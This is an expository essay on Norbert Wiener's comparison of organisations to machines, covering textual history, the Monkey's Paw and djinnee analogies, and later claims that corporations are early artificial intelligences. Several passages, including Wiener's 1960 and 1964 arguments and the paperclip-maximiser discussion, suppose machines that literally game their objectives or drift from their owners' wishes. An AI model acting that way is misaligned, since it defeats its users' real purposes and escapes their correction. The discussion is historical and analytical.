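# Norbert Wiener on machines of metal and machines of flesh and blood

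## What did Wiener write, and in which edition?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. He explained the subject and its social consequences to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which he revised in 1954. Near the end of the revised text, he argued that bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations are machines with people for parts, and that, as with computers, people can get the right answers from them only by asking the right questions.

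In 2019 the literary agent John Brockman published a collection of 25 essays on artificial intelligence (AI) by contributors he had asked to respond to Wiener's book. His publisher has since advertised the collection with a version of the sentence that leaves out the organisations. The full wording is easy to establish, but the date is harder because Wiener's two editions differ a good deal and many people cite the book simply as a work of 1950.

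### Wiener and cybernetics

Wiener took his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and joined MIT in 1919. During the Second World War he worked on anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the gunner has to aim where the aeroplane will be, and the pilot may turn in the meantime. According to The New York Review of Books, Wiener approached the problem with what is now called Wiener measure, which assigns probabilities to whole wandering paths, rather than to single numbers as in ordinary probability theory. With it he could state exactly what the best prediction of a flight path would be. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow then worked to turn the mathematics into electrical and mechanical hardware. The Army could not wait for them to build and test it, and chose a less sophisticated system from Bell Laboratories.

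The general ideas outlasted the hardware. One was feedback, in which a machine or an animal measures the result of its last action and uses the measurement to correct the next. After the war Wiener worked with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth on problems in biology, and met regularly with engineers, anthropologists, psychiatrists and others at small conferences. He gathered the results in *Cybernetics* (1948), whose subtitle, *Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, also defines the field. The field included societies too, since their members act on messages and on reports of what their actions have done.

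He was by then uneasy about who would use the work. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter to a scientist at an aircraft corporation who had asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused to help because, he said, guided missiles had no practical use except to "kill foreign civilians indiscriminately". In *Cybernetics* he wrote that there was only "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of society might outweigh what the new field was adding to the concentration of power. He also avoided money from government agencies and corporations where it might compromise his independence, although MIT was deeply involved in military research. The bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations he later listed were the kinds of organization he had spent a decade working with or declining to work with.

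*The Human Use of Human Beings* was Wiener's version of *Cybernetics* without the mathematics. In the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he called it a "small popular companion". The physicist Seth Lloyd (2019), in Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*, judged *The Human Use of Human Beings* both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong".

### The sentence and its place in the book

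The sentence runs across pages 185 and 186 of the 1989 reprint of the 1954 text. It is in the second-to-last paragraph of Chapter X, "Some Communication Machines and Their Future", which starts with communication devices and ends with machines that make decisions. Wiener writes that he has not been speaking only of machines with "brains of brass and thews of iron". He considers an organisation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" a machine too, and thinks the material makes little difference.

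In the sentence that follows, Wiener writes that we may entrust our decisions to "machines of metal" or to "machines of flesh and blood", which he identifies as "bureaus and vast laboratories and armies and corporations". In either case, "we shall never receive the right answers", he writes, "unless we ask the right questions".

Wiener's "never … unless" means that asking the right question is necessary for getting the right answer. He does not say that it is enough, so a corporation with a well-chosen purpose could still fail in other ways without contradicting the sentence.

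Two short sentences follow, both about organisations. In the first, Wiener writes that a Monkey's Paw of "skin and bone" is as deadly as one of steel, referring to the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story that grants wishes literally, with terrible results. In the second, he uses the djinnee of the *Arabian Nights* as a figure of speech for "a whole corporation". He then closes the chapter with a one-line paragraph, writing that the hour "is very late" and that the choice between good and evil "knocks at our door".

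In the 1954 text, another chapter, "Language, Confusion, and Jam", follows this line on page 187, though the line sounds like the last in the book and people have taken it for that.

### What changed between 1950 and 1954

Houghton Mifflin published the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, 241 pages long, in Boston in 1950. Open Library's entry for the book lists Doubleday's 1954 revision as a separate edition, along with later printings from Da Capo Press (1988) and Free Association Books (1989). The 1989 printing reproduces the 1954 text with an introduction by Steve Heims, a physicist by training who had written a double biography of Wiener and John von Neumann.

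Heims found the two editions significantly different, above all in their stated purpose. In the 1950 edition, Wiener wanted to explain what machines might do in fields that people had thought purely human, and to warn against exploiting those possibilities selfishly. He attacked forms of social organisation in which every order comes from above and nothing returns, which he said were dear to "many Fascists, Strong Men in Business, and Government". In cybernetic terms, these organisations have no feedback. He presented the book as "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings".

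By 1954 Wiener had organised the book around a different theme, the influence of the American physicist Willard Gibbs. Newtonian physicists had described a universe whose past strictly determined its whole future. Gibbs, with Ludwig Boltzmann in Europe, brought statistics into physics, and Wiener now presented the book as a study of how that change had affected science and people's attitude to life. Heims described the new framework as more philosophical and less political. He thought the writing was tighter but missed the "bluntness and pungency" of some earlier comments, which someone had apparently "cleaned up".

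Other cuts had less to do with politics. The 1950 chapter on progress and entropy (roughly, the measure of disorder in a system) was much longer than the revised one. In it, Wiener discussed American dependence on foreign oil, copper and tin, the chance of an energy crisis, and synthetic foods that might contain traces of carcinogens. The revision replaced all of this with some newer science, including the work of the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby.

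The largest political cut was in the closing pages. In both editions Wiener ends by comparing the Catholic Church with the Communist Party, and both with the American government's conduct in the Cold War. In the 1950 version, which Heims reprinted as an appendix, Wiener accuses American military men and "merchant princes" of admiring Soviet propaganda technique, likens the FBI in its role of political censor to the Soviet secret police, and calls teachers' loyalty oaths and congressional committees a new inquisition. Little of this criticism of America survived into 1954. Heims conjectured that the change was connected with the politics of that year, when the government held its security hearings against the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and that a publisher would have preferred a safer focus. Heims added that Wiener was busy with other projects and took no great interest in the revision,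 though he must have agreed to it.

### Was the sentence already there in 1950?

Heims did not say whether the first edition, published in 1950, contains the sentence, and it is not in the two pages he reprinted from that edition. Whether it appears elsewhere in the 1950 text remains unconfirmed, as do its chapter, page and exact wording if it does.

Wiener certainly changed Chapter X for the second edition, because on page 181 he mentions what developments of the 1950s "have already shown", which he could hardly have written for a book published in 1950. So the chapter's presence in the second edition doesn't show what was in the first. The ending of the 1950 edition does offer some indirect evidence. Wiener complains there that Americans are "again" holding themselves back by worshipping know-how (skill in achieving purposes) in place of know-what (judgement about which purposes to pursue).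 He would not have written "again" unless he had already drawn the contrast earlier in the book. In the 1954 text he draws it on page 183, and the argument that follows leads straight to the machines of flesh and blood. Some form of that argument was therefore probably in print in 1950. The sentence may well have been there too, but the word "again" isn't enough to establish that.

A longer version of the chapter's last line also circulates, and it raises the same difficulty. In this version, Wiener follows the knock at the door with a demand that we stop kissing "the whip that lashes us". Chapter X of the 1954 text has no such line. The *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* review of Brockman's collection, in the extract on Edge's *'Possible Minds'* page (2019), quotes the late hour and the knock from "a 1950 book" but not the whip. The line could come from the first edition, since Heims noticed this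 sort of bluntness disappearing, but that is a guess. Until someone finds the line in the 1950 printing, it can't safely be quoted as Wiener's.

### The shortened quotation

Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019) collects essays by physicists, computer scientists, philosophers and artists' advocates, with an introduction that begins by calling AI "today's story". In its description of the 2020 paperback, Penguin Random House says that Wiener's book "ended with a warning" and quotes the warning. The quotation starts mid-sentence, at "we shall never receive the right answers", and includes only the last 16 of the sentence's 43 words. After an ellipsis, it continues with Wiener's words about the late hour and the knock at the door.

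Every word is Wiener's, but the quotation omits the first half, which names the bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, and its ellipsis replaces the two sentences about the paw of skin and bone and the corporation as djinnee. These cuts remove every reference to organisations. A reader who sees what is left in an advertisement about good AI and evil AI will naturally assume that Wiener was talking only about questions people put to computers, when he had just made a point of including questions put to organisations. The omission is odd in this volume, since one of its contributors, the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis, wrote his essay about corporations and nation states.

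The claim about the ending is also wrong for both editions. The 1954 text continues for another chapter, and the 1950 text ends with the attack on American inquisitions and a hope for a better America. These errors are in the publisher's copy, and a critic could attribute them to Brockman himself only if they also appeared in his introduction.

### Citing it

The evidence supports citing Norbert Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society*, second edition, 1954, Chapter X, with pages 185–186 for the 1989 Free Association Books reprint. The chapter number helps readers who own a different printing of the revised text. The book first appeared in 1950, but whether that edition contains the sentence is unverified. Wiener himself dated *The Human Use of Human Beings* to 1950 in footnotes in his preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* and in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964),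 although he had revised the text by then.

A writer short of space can leave out the djinnee and the late hour without changing the claim. The four examples, or at least the phrase "machines of flesh and blood", are needed to preserve Wiener's comparison between organisations and computers.

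## What did Wiener mean by machines of flesh and blood?

In the last dozen pages of Chapter X, Wiener moves from a machine that chooses a chess move to one that might choose a military or political policy, and then to machines of flesh and blood, which are groups of people who, he thinks, already choose policy mechanically. He describes one such group at work in the Cold War before listing bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as examples.

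### From chess to government

A machine could play perfect chess only by following every line to the end of the game, which would take far too long. Wiener had therefore suggested a machine that looks two moves ahead, uses a simple method to score the positions it could reach, and moves towards the best. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories improved the scoring by including factors such as control of the board. His machine would also look further ahead whenever the position was unstable, such as when a king was in check. Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that it might reach a high amateur or even a master level.

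Wiener also expected machines that would learn from past games. Their designers could build in the rules of chess as a constraint, which no amount of play would change, or give the machine a statistical preference for certain behaviour. He warned that without the constraint, a chess machine that learns might start doing something else "without notice".

Shannon had suggested that his machine could be a first step towards one that would evaluate military situations and find the best move. Wiener took this seriously because game theory had made such an impression in Washington. Game theory, the subject of a book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is the mathematics of players who each plan assuming that their opponents will also play as well as possible. Government agencies were already trying to apply it to war.

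Wiener then quotes at length from the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle, who reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, less than ten weeks after the book came out. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, describes Dubarle as a theologian with a passion for logic. Dubarle first described a machine that would collect information, such as data on production and markets, and use average human psychology to work out how a situation would probably develop. He then imagined a state using such a machine for all its political decisions. If government is a game in von Neumann's sense, this *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, would make the state the best-informed player in every part of it. Everyone else would have to choose between ruin and co-operation, and the state could enforce that choice without violence.

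Dubarle doubted that anyone would build it soon, because the rules of human affairs are incomplete and change as people react to results. He gave the example of the Gallup Poll's failure in the 1948 American presidential election. He thought prediction could become stable only if the mass of people were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or if there were enough goodwill for everyone to leave decisions to a few.

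Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted Dubarle's French text in *Règne machinal* (2021). It differs from Wiener's translation in two important places. Wiener wrote "the lovers of the best of worlds", but Dubarle put *meilleur des mondes* in quotation marks, a sarcastic reference to the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. In Wiener's translation, the machine uses quantities that one can measure, but the French can also mean measures that a government can take, which is how Triclot reads it. On that reading, the machine would compare policies as well as forecast events, which makes it more like a chess machine.

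Wiener replied that he did not fear this machine as a possible ruler, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. He feared that some people would use such machines to increase their control over the rest, and that political leaders would govern without the machine, through techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if someone had conceived them mechanically. He wrote that a sort of *machine à gouverner* was already operating on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of a "mechanistic technique" suited to a "machine-like group of men" who made policy. He was describing a machine of flesh and blood, though he does not use the phrase until three pages later.

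Dubarle had retreated by then. According to Triclot, he wrote in the journal *Esprit* in September 1950 that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Wiener did not mention this in 1954. Dubarle's retreat does little to weaken Wiener's argument, because the danger that worried Wiener did not depend on anyone building the machine.

### Know-how and know-what

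People with powerful techniques might still use them well if they knew what they wanted, but Wiener doubted that Americans did. Newspapers had praised American know-how ever since the atomic bomb, he wrote, but the country was short of know-what, which mattered more. His example is a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano, an instrument that plays itself. Within a week or two it was clear that the engineer was fascinated by the mechanism and the difficulties its inventors had overcome, and had no particular interest in the music. Wiener thought this a fine attitude in a second-year high-school student, but left readers to judge it in someone on whom the country's cultural future depended.

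The engineer's indifference to music was harmless, but Wiener thought the same indifference to purpose was much more dangerous in people who had split the atom. He contrasted it with the Greek sense of tragedy, in which Prometheus brings fire to humanity and suffers for it. Someone with that sense would not hand a machine "the responsibility for his choice of good and evil" without still accepting full responsibility himself. Know-how alone leads people to admire the skill of the machine's decisions without asking much about the principles behind them.

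### The Monkey's Paw and the djinnee

Wiener sorts decision machines into two types, each named after a story. A Monkey's Paw machine cannot learn and is "completely literal-minded". A djinnee machine learns and bases its decisions on what it has learned.

In Jacobs's version of the story, in *The Lady of the Barge and Other Stories*, a Mr White acquires a dried paw that grants wishes. His son Herbert suggests, half in fun, that he wish for two hundred pounds to pay off the house. The next day a representative of Herbert's employers, Maw and Meggins, comes to say that Herbert has died in the machinery. The firm denies all liability but offers the parents two hundred pounds in consideration of his services.

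Wiener mistakenly gives the sum as one hundred pounds in 1954, but has the correct figure in both later retellings. The error doesn't affect his argument, because the wish and the payment still match. The outcome meets every term of the wish but defeats its purpose. Mr White asked for an amount of money without adding the condition that Herbert should live, which he would have valued far above the money if anyone had asked him.

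Jacobs's details suit Wiener's argument better than Wiener indicated in Chapter X. The wish comes true through the ordinary working of a company, with nothing visibly magical. A factory has an accident, the firm pays compensation, and the man who brings the news asks the parents to understand that he is "merely obeying orders".

The djinnee comes from the *Arabian Nights*. A fisherman breaks the seal on a jar and releases a spirit who had at first meant to reward his liberator with power and riches, but over the ages had decided to kill him instead. The spirit's intentions had changed with experience, and the fisherman had no say in the change. Wiener wrote that a machine that learns is likewise "in no way" obliged to decide as we would have, or in a way we would accept.

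The two types call for different precautions. Before using a Monkey's Paw machine, people can examine the laws it follows and check that they accept the results. That check is not enough for a djinnee machine, because its later decisions may depend on experience it has not yet had. Wiener holds the user responsible in both cases. He wrote that someone who throws the problem of his responsibility onto a machine casts it "to the winds" and will find it coming back "seated on the whirlwind".

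There is a reasonable argument behind that image. Handing over a decision is itself a decision, and a person makes it. The obvious objection is that it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a choice he could not foresee. Wiener could reply that the user of a djinnee machine can foresee that it may act unexpectedly, and so is responsible for taking that risk. But he takes a harsher position, recommending a tragic view in which punishment also falls on people whose only crime is ignorance.

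### Does the warning depend on people being cogs?

Wiener's moral claim in the passage on flesh and blood is that organisations treat people as cogs and not "in their full right as responsible human beings". His practical claim is that an organisation, like a computer, answers only the question it is given.

Wiener makes his practical claim depend on his moral one. He calls an organisation a machine because of the way it uses people, and then warns that such machines need the right questions. But the warning applies however an organisation treats people. Suppose the members of a co-operative vote on everything, treat one another well, and agree to judge the year by the tonnes they ship. They may ship many tonnes of something nobody wants, even though none of them is treated as a cog. A galley rowed by slaves, on the other hand, will reach the right port if the captain names it.

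Wiener later defined a machine more broadly, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), as "a device for converting incoming messages into outgoing messages". This definition doesn't require metal or ill-treatment, so it also covers a humane organisation and arguably a single person. Calling a corporation a machine in this sense doesn't tell us whether it will take its instructions literally, which has to be shown separately.

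Using people as cogs is likely to make an organisation follow instructions more literally, because it removes their chance to correct a bad question. A clerk whose job is only to carry out orders can't tell the director that the question is wrong, as a clerk who is free to think and object could. Wiener had attacked one-way organisations of this sort in 1950. In 1964 he described a kind of boss who picks "meek, self-effacing" subordinates and is delighted to find that machines can replace them, since a machine will never reprove him even with "a questioning glance". He offers no evidence of how often using people this way makes an organisation more literal.

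### Bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations

Wiener does not explain his four examples in Chapter X, but his letters and an earlier chapter give a fair idea of what he meant.

The best evidence for his view of armies is his refusal in 1947 to send a wartime paper to a missile engineer, whom Triclot places at Boeing. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) objected both to the missiles and to military secrecy. During the war the military had restricted talk between scientists, even those working on the same project, and he wrote that continuing this in peacetime would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist". He also wrote that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He was willing to limit what he published, but not to accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". This is the same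 complaint he made about cogs, and here it came from experience, because the army had tried to use him as one.

Wiener described the laboratories in "Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy", Chapter VII of the 1954 book. During the war, a type of equation he had helped to solve came up in his own work and at least two unrelated projects. Each project had its own level of secrecy, so nobody could pass on the solution, and making the results available to all of them took the equivalent of three independent discoveries. Wiener put the delay at six months to a year, probably considerably more. He compared scientists in such organisations to sentries who march to the end of their beat, turn round and march back. He argued that ideas are fertile when a scientist goes far enough into a neighbour's field to absorb them, and that a "preassigned path" prevents this.

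He also worried that this had left the young unable to imagine a project without large numbers of people and large amounts of money. Time's *The Danger of Importance* reports a talk at Wabash College in Indiana in which he complained that the war effort had taken in "every available young man", including many who were not yet ready to work freely on their own.

Wiener wrote about corporations in a letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the car workers' union. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) said that a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether to go into making automatic control mechanisms. He had in mind a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from instruments, drive the machinery and check the results. He expected it to lead to "the factory without employees". He thought the resulting unemployment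 could "only be disastrous" with industry as it then was. He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if there was a war.

He had turned the company down, but he knew that others would soon have the same idea. So he offered to back the union, without payment, whether it chose to develop the machines itself and keep the profits for labour or to suppress them altogether. Failing that, he would look for an honest industrial group, though he admitted he knew of none honest and strong enough to be trusted with the work. In this letter, Wiener objects to the very question the corporation is asking, which is how to produce with less labour. He had little success with other unions. Adamson, in *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, recounts that a leader of the typographers' union basically ignored his warning that machines would take over the trade within a generation.

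The bureaus are the hardest to identify. Wiener probably meant government offices in general, including the agencies he says were "bent on" putting game theory to military use. In Chapter VII he also mentions the Circumlocution Office, the department in Dickens's *Little Dorrit* whose hereditary officials wear out an inventor by sending him from one office to another.

### Hobbes, Butler and Weber

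The idea of an organisation as a machine made of people was already old. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an artificial man, with sovereignty for its soul, magistrates for its joints, and reward and punishment for its nerves. He used this image to argue for strong government. Hobbes appears in Chapter X only through Dubarle, who thought the *machine à gouverner* would make the old Leviathan look like "a pleasant joke".

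Wiener discusses Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes a treatise on the evolution of machines. In Wiener's summary, Butler's machines cannot act by themselves but conquer mankind by using people as their "subordinate organs". This is close to Wiener's own description of people used as cogs and levers, except that his machine can be made entirely of people, with no metal. Wiener said he was underlining Butler's warning, but he also advised readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, because nobody in Butler's time could have understood how automata behave.

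Wiener's wording most closely matches that of the German sociologist Max Weber. Scholars commonly credit Weber with calling bureaucracy a living machine in a 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany, and with comparing it with the lifeless machines of the factory. Anyone quoting the phrase would need to check it against the German first. Wiener does not mention Weber in Chapter X, so the similar wording does not prove that Weber influenced him.

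Meanwhile in France, the engineer Louis Couffignal, who led the country's early work on digital calculators, was using the comparison in the other direction. He modelled his machine on an office of human calculators, and said that arranging its parts was above all a problem in the scientific organisation of work. According to Triclot, the design had no stored program, and the project failed in 1952.

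### How Wiener restated the point in 1960 and 1964

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) stated the practical claim more generally. He wrote that we should expect bad results wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose without fully communicating about it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want.

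He had also become more worried about the machines themselves. Draughts programs could now beat the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours of play and training, and he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He now thought the catastrophe that Butler foresaw was coming nearer. Adamson says that the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel was wrong to credit Wiener with the theory that machines will eventually make decisions independently of people, and cites the reply to Dubarle as proof. Adamson's reading is fair to the 1954 text, but by 1960 Wiener had moved some way towards the view Mandel attributed to him.

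Wiener's 1960 argument fits organisations less neatly. Much of the danger it describes comes from speed, because a machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing. Corporations and armies are not usually faster than the people who run them. But Wiener also said that similar problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He does not mention corporations in this part of the article. His example is science, where fifty years are like a day in one person's life, so an individual scientist can hardly tell whether the whole enterprise serves the ends he cares about.

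In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener changed his account of the two types of machine. In 1954 he had called machines literal-minded if they could not learn. Now he expected machines that learn to be "similarly literal-minded". A machine set to win a game would aim only at victory under the rules. A djinnee machine could therefore fail in the same way as the Monkey's Paw, by finding unforeseen ways to grant exactly what someone had asked for.

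He also returned to the need to ask the right questions, and added that we must ask them "in advance". He explained that people usually get what they want by feedback, so they can turn back before it is too late. The danger is greatest when nobody can inspect the process until it has finished. This usefully qualifies his 1954 sentence, because people who can check an organisation's work halfway through may get the right answer even if they began with the wrong question.

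Wiener still compared machines with organisations when he wrote about blame. He suggested that one reason people admire machines is that they want to shift responsibility for a dangerous decision to chance, to "human superiors and their policies", or to a device they cannot fully understand. He mentioned the defence of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official, and the custom of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges. He predicted that the official who starts the next atomic war will ease his conscience in the same way.

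He was much more cautious about any science of organisations. He wrote that economic and social statistics change their meaning with every new invention, so society was a "bad proving ground" for cybernetics and researchers should test its ideas in engineering and biology first. He still thought it justifiable and useful to compare the body politic to the body of an individual.

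## Were corporations the first artificial intelligences?

The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis thinks they were. In his essay *The First Machine Intelligences*, in *Possible Minds* (2019), he uses Wiener's passage on machines of flesh and blood as the epigraph and credits Wiener with being the first to identify corporations and bureaus as "the first intelligent machines". Wiener did not go that far. Hillis also does not separate the question of whether a corporation has goals of its own from the question of whether it is cleverer than people, though the case that it has goals is much stronger.

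### Hillis's argument

Hillis writes that even in Wiener's time large organisations could not operate without telephones, telegraphs, radios and tabulating machines, and that today they depend on computer networks and databases. He therefore calls them hybrids of people and the information technology they use to coordinate. A hybrid can know more than any one person, make more complex plans and command far greater resources. On this basis he calls it a superintelligence. This is a loose use of the word, which usually means a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

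Hillis writes that people build organisations to serve themselves, but states do not always act for their citizens, or companies for their shareholders, and charities and religious orders drift from their founding principles. He concludes that organisations have emergent goals that nobody chose, which arise from the interaction of many people and procedures. These goals often contradict one another, as a person's do, but he considers them real because they "direct action". In his view, people who talk about what General Motors is trying to do "are not speaking in metaphors".

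Hillis had made a milder version of the argument four years earlier in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015), where he described governments and corporations as "semi-autonomous constructions" that had developed goals of their own but still served people, if imperfectly. He wrote that we could not feed seven billion people without them. He expected thinking machines to be "like that, only more so".

Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, a talk published on Edge, went further and argued that nobody controls these organisations. His example was Facebook, where conspiracy groups flourished because of the business model, although neither Mark Zuckerberg nor anyone else there had decided that they should. He also described how technology has reduced employees' discretion. A clerk could once ignore a company policy that was unkind or made no sense. Now the policy is often built into the software, and the clerk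 can't solve the customer's problem even if he wants to. This is close to what Wiener meant by using people as cogs.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Hillis argues that no individual can control a corporation, and his "very fundamental reason" is the law of requisite variety, which Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. In Hillis's version, a controller needs as many states as the thing it controls, and a corporation can be in vastly more states than one person can.

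Ashby's own version is narrower. Suppose *d* different disturbances can affect a system, the controller has *r* possible responses, and, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *d*/*r*. With six disturbances and two responses, at least three outcomes remain possible. To produce the same outcome every time, the controller needs six responses.

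So the controller has to match only the variety that would upset the outcome he cares about. A thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off will keep a room near the right temperature, although the air molecules can be arranged in countless ways. Likewise, a chief executive can close a factory without knowing what each person in it does.

The law does support the more modest conclusion that nobody at the top can control everything a large organisation does. That would explain why, as Hillis reports, heads of state are frustrated when people imagine that a leader can simply solve a problem. But it doesn't show that the organisation is intelligent, since the weather is also too complicated for anyone to control.

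### Is this what Wiener said?

Hillis's epigraph includes all four of Wiener's examples, unlike the publisher's advertisement, but his ellipsis also removes the sentence about the djinnee as a figure of speech for a corporation. The omission is awkward because Hillis later says that talk of what a company wants is not a metaphor.

The sentence Hillis left out doesn't refute him, though. Calling a general a fox is a figure of speech, but the general may still have plans. Wiener's djinnee might also go against its owners' wishes. The omitted sentence is therefore the closest Wiener comes in this passage to giving a corporation a will of its own, and Hillis could have quoted it in support of his view.

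The rest of the passage supports him less. Wiener calls organisations machines, but he does not call them intelligent or say that they have goals of their own. In *Cybernetics* he had argued that a community may have more or less information available to it than its members do. He thought that large communities did badly because the rich and powerful controlled their means of communication, and he concluded that the State is "stupider than most of its components".

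The two men also had different worries. Wiener warned people who put the wrong question to an organisation, whereas Hillis warns about organisations that pursue goals nobody gave them. A corporation of the kind Hillis describes could pursue some other goal even if someone put exactly the right question to it.

Hillis's argument about hybrids is stronger. He leaves open whether Wiener saw that organisations depend on information technology, but Wiener surely did. Early in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener argued that we can understand society only by studying its messages and communication facilities.

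### Slow AIs

Several writers have made the comparison without relying on Wiener. Kuipers (2012), at the University of Michigan, thought the risk of robots taking over the world was very small, but argued that people already share the world with artificial agents, namely corporations. He wanted society to define the rights and responsibilities of both people and corporations.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross gave the idea its best-known name when he called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He said that artificial intelligence arrived in this form between 1553 and 1844. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let people register a company for a fee. Before that, they had needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

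Stross compared companies with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. A company's overt goal may be to make cars or beer, but every company also has an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because otherwise it goes bust or a bigger one takes it over. He admitted that the comparison is inexact, since real companies also try to enter new markets and have to please whoever is in charge. He didn't mention Wiener in his account of corporations.

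Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, published his version on BuzzFeed News the same month. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries. Such a machine might accidentally destroy humanity by pursuing its task too hard. Chiang thought that technology executives imagined this because their own companies behaved that way. In a line that Salon (2017) quoted, he wrote that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He was writing about capitalism in Silicon Valley, and Wiener had no obvious influence on his argument. According to Boing Boing (2017), both Chiang and Stross saw executives projecting onto computers their fear of businesses they only "nominally command".

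The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted half of this argument in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed that corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers, which push towards a target and ignore most of what people value. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy their offline friendships, for example, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He rejected, however, the use of this likeness to dismiss fears about AI. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody takes that as proof that they will never exist. He added that the worry began with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, so the psychology of billionaires could hardly explain it.

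One of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was really arguing about capitalism, and that calling capitalism dangerous in the way people fear AI will be doesn't imply that AI is safe. That seems a fair reading of Chiang's comparison. But Chiang had also complained that superintelligence was too poorly defined for anyone to predict what form it would take, and Alexander was entitled to answer that complaint.

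Runciman (2023), a professor of politics at Cambridge, turned the comparison into a history in *The Handover*. He calls states and corporations the forerunners of AI and says they also brought it about, because their power made it possible to build thinking machines. He uses "the First Singularity" for the period when they spread across the world, economic growth took off and life expectancy more than doubled. He starts from Hobbes's artificial man and doesn't mention Wiener in his introduction. He is more cautious than Hillis about what these bodies are, writing that they may have a mind or a will, or be "simply a big, clunking fist".

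Glen Weyl offers a more recent version of this idea in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), where he says that superintelligence "is already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. He thinks engineers make digital systems dangerous when they separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback they need to maintain homeostasis, or internal stability. Feedback and homeostasis are standard terms in cybernetics, though Weyl doesn't credit Wiener in these remarks.

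If religions and cultures count, corporations were not the first. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who was in the audience for Hillis's talk, suggested that even a community of foragers might be a superintelligence compared with one of its members. Runciman counts only modern organisations, because people can copy them from place to place, much as they copy machines, and the copies work whoever is in them. Hillis requires tight coordination. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks brought up the East India Company, Hillis said that it had not held together as effectively as companies do now. Brooks later answered that the company had taught its clerks to write and calculate uniformly, so that any clerk could replace another. That training sounds like an information technology, and it seems to fit Wiener's idea of machines of flesh and blood.

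### Have people done badly out of it?

Gopnik accepted that large organisations have power and goals of their own, but she doubted that this had been bad for people. As these organisations spread with industrialisation, people became healthier and had fewer accidents. She saw no reason in principle why a corporation's goals had to be misaligned with those of individuals.

Hillis replied that it was "a matter of power balance". People can still influence corporations, he said, but technology has done more to help large corporations coordinate and gather resources than to help individuals influence them. Gopnik asked how this differed from the position of the potter Josiah Wedgwood in 1780. Hillis said that Google can set a policy and check that everyone follows it, which the East India Company could not do. Gopnik answered that factories were invented partly for this reason.

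Seth Lloyd agreed with Hillis about the history, saying that life expectancy, nutrition and height had declined in England between 1730 and 1850 as people moved into factories. He was probably wrong about life expectancy. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield, who reconstructed the English population from parish registers, found that it rose somewhat over the period as a whole, though people in the industrial towns died much younger.

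Hillis eventually said that by "now" he meant the whole period since the railway and the telegraph. This greatly weakens his argument, because most of the improvement in health that Gopnik had in mind then falls within the period he is worried about. He can still say that the balance will tip later, but he admitted he was not sure when. The psychologist Tom Griffiths offered him a better answer. Technology companies often say they are only doing what others did before, but better. Griffiths pointed out that this may be enough to cause harm, since the faults in a goal may not show until someone pursues it efficiently.

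Gopnik's evidence is also limited, because health improved for many reasons, including medicine and clean water, and a general trend can't show how much of the improvement was due to corporations. The trend also doesn't count against the claim that corporations have goals, which she had already granted.

### Goals without superintelligence

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group can have goals. They define an agent as a system that has some representation of how things are, some motivation about how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A system needs very little intelligence to meet this definition. One of their examples is a small robot that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright.

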